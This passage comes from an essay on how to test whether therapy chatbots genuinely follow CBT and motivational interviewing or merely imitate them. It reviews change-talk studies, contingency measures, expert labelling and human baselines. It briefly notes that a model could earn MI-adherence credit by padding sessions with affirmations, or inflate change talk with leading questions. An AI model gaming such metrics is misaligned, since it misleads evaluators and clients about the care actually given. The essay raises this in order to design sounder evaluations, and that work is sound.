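*DMT-CBT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It simulated six-session courses of CBT in which the therapist assigned homework and returned to it later. The system keeps a structured record of the client's beliefs, emotions, homework and progress, and passes it from one session to the next. The system identified the stage of treatment correctly 93% of the time but chose correctly among three kinds of intervention only 61% of the time. Keeping track of a course of therapy thus seems easier than deciding what to do next, though the stages follow a planned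 sequence, which must make them easier to identify.

The evidence from *DMT-CBT* is limited in other ways. GPT-4.1-mini generated both sides of the training sessions, and Liu and colleagues relied mainly on automated judges to compare systems. The study also didn't compare the therapist's responses when the same client had different homework results.

*TheraMind* (2025) includes a direct measure of continuity, which scores how well a counsellor refers to past conversations and builds on them. Referring to them is easier than building on them. A model could say, "Last week you were going to try the canteen," and then carry on as though the result didn't matter.

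### Change talk as evidence

For MI, researchers can also look at what the client says next, because the method is supposed to bring out the client's own arguments for change, known as change talk. *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) tested this with nine clinical psychology students as counsellors and 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. Each counsellor alternated between periods of trying to evoke change talk and responding to it, and periods of analysing the client's drinking without giving change talk any special response. The share of change talk was 1.19 standard deviations higher when the counsellors evoked it, a large effect. The clients were the same in both conditions, so the counsellors' behaviour almost certainly caused the difference.

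A language model could counsel clients while switching back and forth between its default style and motivational interviewing (MI). If it follows MI, the share of change talk, meaning clients' statements in favour of changing, should be higher during MI than during the default style. If it only imitates MI, its replies will sound different after each switch, but the share of change talk should stay about the same. The clients would have to be real people, because a simulated client might produce change talk just because the conversation looks like MI.

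Studies of human counsellors suggest that clients' replies depend more on whether a remark is about changing or staying the same than on whether it is an MI technique. In 109 sessions with smokers who had heart disease, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* found that change talk followed 76% of reflections about quitting and 66% of questions about quitting. Sustain talk followed 58% of reflections about continuing to smoke, so change talk followed at most 42% of them. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports that patients with schizophrenia answered affirmations and statements about their autonomy with neutral talk nine times out of ten.

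*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports a similar result for clients with substance use problems. Change talk followed general MI-consistent remarks 44 times, when chance would have produced about 43. It was much more likely after questions and reflections about changing. A model could therefore earn credit for MI-adherent behaviour by filling a session with affirmations, without affecting what the client says about change. But these studies can't prove that the counsellor's remark caused the client's answer, because counsellors may reflect on quitting when clients are already talking about it.

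*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) provides the best evidence of this kind for a language model. In the study, 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about 19 minutes. An automated coder, which agreed reasonably well with human coders, classified 59% of the smokers' statements as change talk. The figure was 53% in a collection of good human counselling demonstrations and 23% in a collection of poor ones. A week later, the smokers' average confidence had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10.

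The results are encouraging, but the study had no control group. The people in the human demonstrations were different clients, so the small lead over good counsellors means little. Paid volunteers may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The researchers also mainly selected people with low confidence, whose scores would tend to rise somewhat at the next survey anyway. To attribute the change talk to MI, they would have to randomly assign some of the smokers to the same model in its default style.

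The chatbot's prompt does contain a rule that would suit the contingency measure. The clinicians wanted the model to wait until sustain talk had declined before planning with the client, so the prompt included a rule about when to start. The researchers released most of their data, including the transcripts and the automated codes. Someone could use them to calculate how often the chatbot started planning with smokers who were still defending their habit and how often with smokers who had stopped defending it.

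Change talk can also be inflated. The coding instructions in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) count a client's agreement with change talk offered by the therapist as change talk. If a chatbot says, "You'd like to quit for your daughter, wouldn't you?" and the smoker answers "Yes," the smoker has produced change talk without finding a reason of their own. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) addresses a related problem by reporting what share of the change talk came in response to advice. Two of the three systems in that study tended to lead with advice, which is hardly MI even when it is effective.

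Researchers could exclude bare agreement and weight the remaining statements by strength. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* describes a scale from −5 to +5 on which "I swear I will never use marijuana" would presumably score higher than "I want to cut back".

Change talk, even when measured well, is a weak sign of whether the counsellor followed MI. *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.11 between the share of MI-consistent behaviour and the share of change talk. A model that follows MI could therefore easily fail to increase change talk in a small trial. A clear increase that disappeared whenever the model stopped using MI would be much more informative than no increase.

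### Testing human therapists in the same way

Human therapists might also fail these tests. Some research on responsiveness found that therapists did not adjust where one might expect them to, and novices are known for reciting the manual. If experienced CBT therapists had a contingency of 0.45 for asking about evidence, it would be unfair to call a model an imitator because it scored 0.40. Human therapists therefore need to take the same test, in writing and with the same time to read each conversation.

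A therapist who saw both halves of a matched pair would notice what had changed, so researchers could give each of 20 therapists ten conversations from different pairs. This would produce 200 replies, 100 for each kind of case. The score would describe the group rather than any one therapist, but that is enough for a comparison with a model. Researchers could also test people with no training in the method. If they scored as high as the trained therapists, the test would be measuring ordinary conversational sense.

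Some evidence suggests that written cases could predict what therapists do with clients. *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* compared veterinarians' MI skills in simulated consultations with what their real clients said. Clients of veterinarians who had reached a moderate level in the simulation expressed 1.55 times as much change talk as clients of untrained veterinarians with poor skills. However, the share of change talk, which is what predicts behaviour, did not differ detectably. Whether the same link holds for language models would need to be tested.

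### Agreeing on the cases first

Experts often disagree about the right move, and wrong labels would make a test's results misleading. Suppose the invented follower from the earlier example takes a test in which 20% of the cases of each kind are mislabelled. It would appear to ask for evidence in 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 66% of the cases labelled as calling for it, and in 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 24% of those labelled as ruling it out. Its measured contingency would fall from 0.70 to 0.42, although its behaviour was the same.

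The solution is to get experts to agree on the answers before testing any model. A panel of experts in the method would read each conversation separately and mark the move as called for, optional or ruled out. The researchers would keep a pair only if, say, nine of ten experts gave the expected answer for both versions. Agreement should be easier to reach on this than on the best reply, on which experts in earlier studies barely agreed. Two therapists may prefer different questions for a client and still agree that the therapist shouldn't ask for the same evidence again at that point.

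The choice of standard can change the results considerably. In the study by Baldo and colleagues, the models' rate of matching the clinician with tools rose from 63% to 73% when the researchers accepted moves seen by at least one psychologist instead of requiring a majority. Researchers who choose the standard after seeing the replies could unintentionally make a model look better or worse.

A test that keeps only the cases on which experts agree would miss much of a therapist's skill, which lies in handling the others. *Training students to become responsive therapists* notes that responsiveness is very hard to measure because nobody can determine it before the situation arises. Boswell and colleagues also point to modular treatments, which let therapists choose from a menu of strategies and arrange them differently for each patient. In such a treatment, the experts would mark many moves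 as optional. A high contingency would therefore show that a model follows the method's clear rules, but not that it has good clinical judgement.

### What behaviour can't settle

A model could pass all of these tests without understanding therapy the way a person does. In principle, a huge table listing the right reply to every possible conversation would pass too. Replacing a model's stated plan with a different one could show whether the plan affects the reply, but not whether the model understands the plan or the reply.

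This doesn't matter much to someone who asks whether a chatbot is really doing CBT because they want the treatment described in the manual. They need the chatbot to ask for evidence when they have given none and to stop asking when they have given enough. A clinic choosing between two chatbots has much the same needs and would learn most from pairs in which the method conflicts with a model's default style.

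Inner understanding matters more to a client who takes "genuine" to mean that someone understands what they have been through. High contingency is no evidence of inner understanding, and a company shouldn't use it to suggest that its chatbot understands or cares about its users.

How a model passes a behavioural test can matter in practice, because no test covers everything clients say. A model that had learned the reason for collecting evidence before drawing conclusions would probably handle an unusual client sensibly, but one that had learned a hundred separate cues that happened to work in the test might not. Including clients unlike any in the published examples can reduce this doubt but can't remove it. Evidence from inside the model would be useful for situations nobody has tested.
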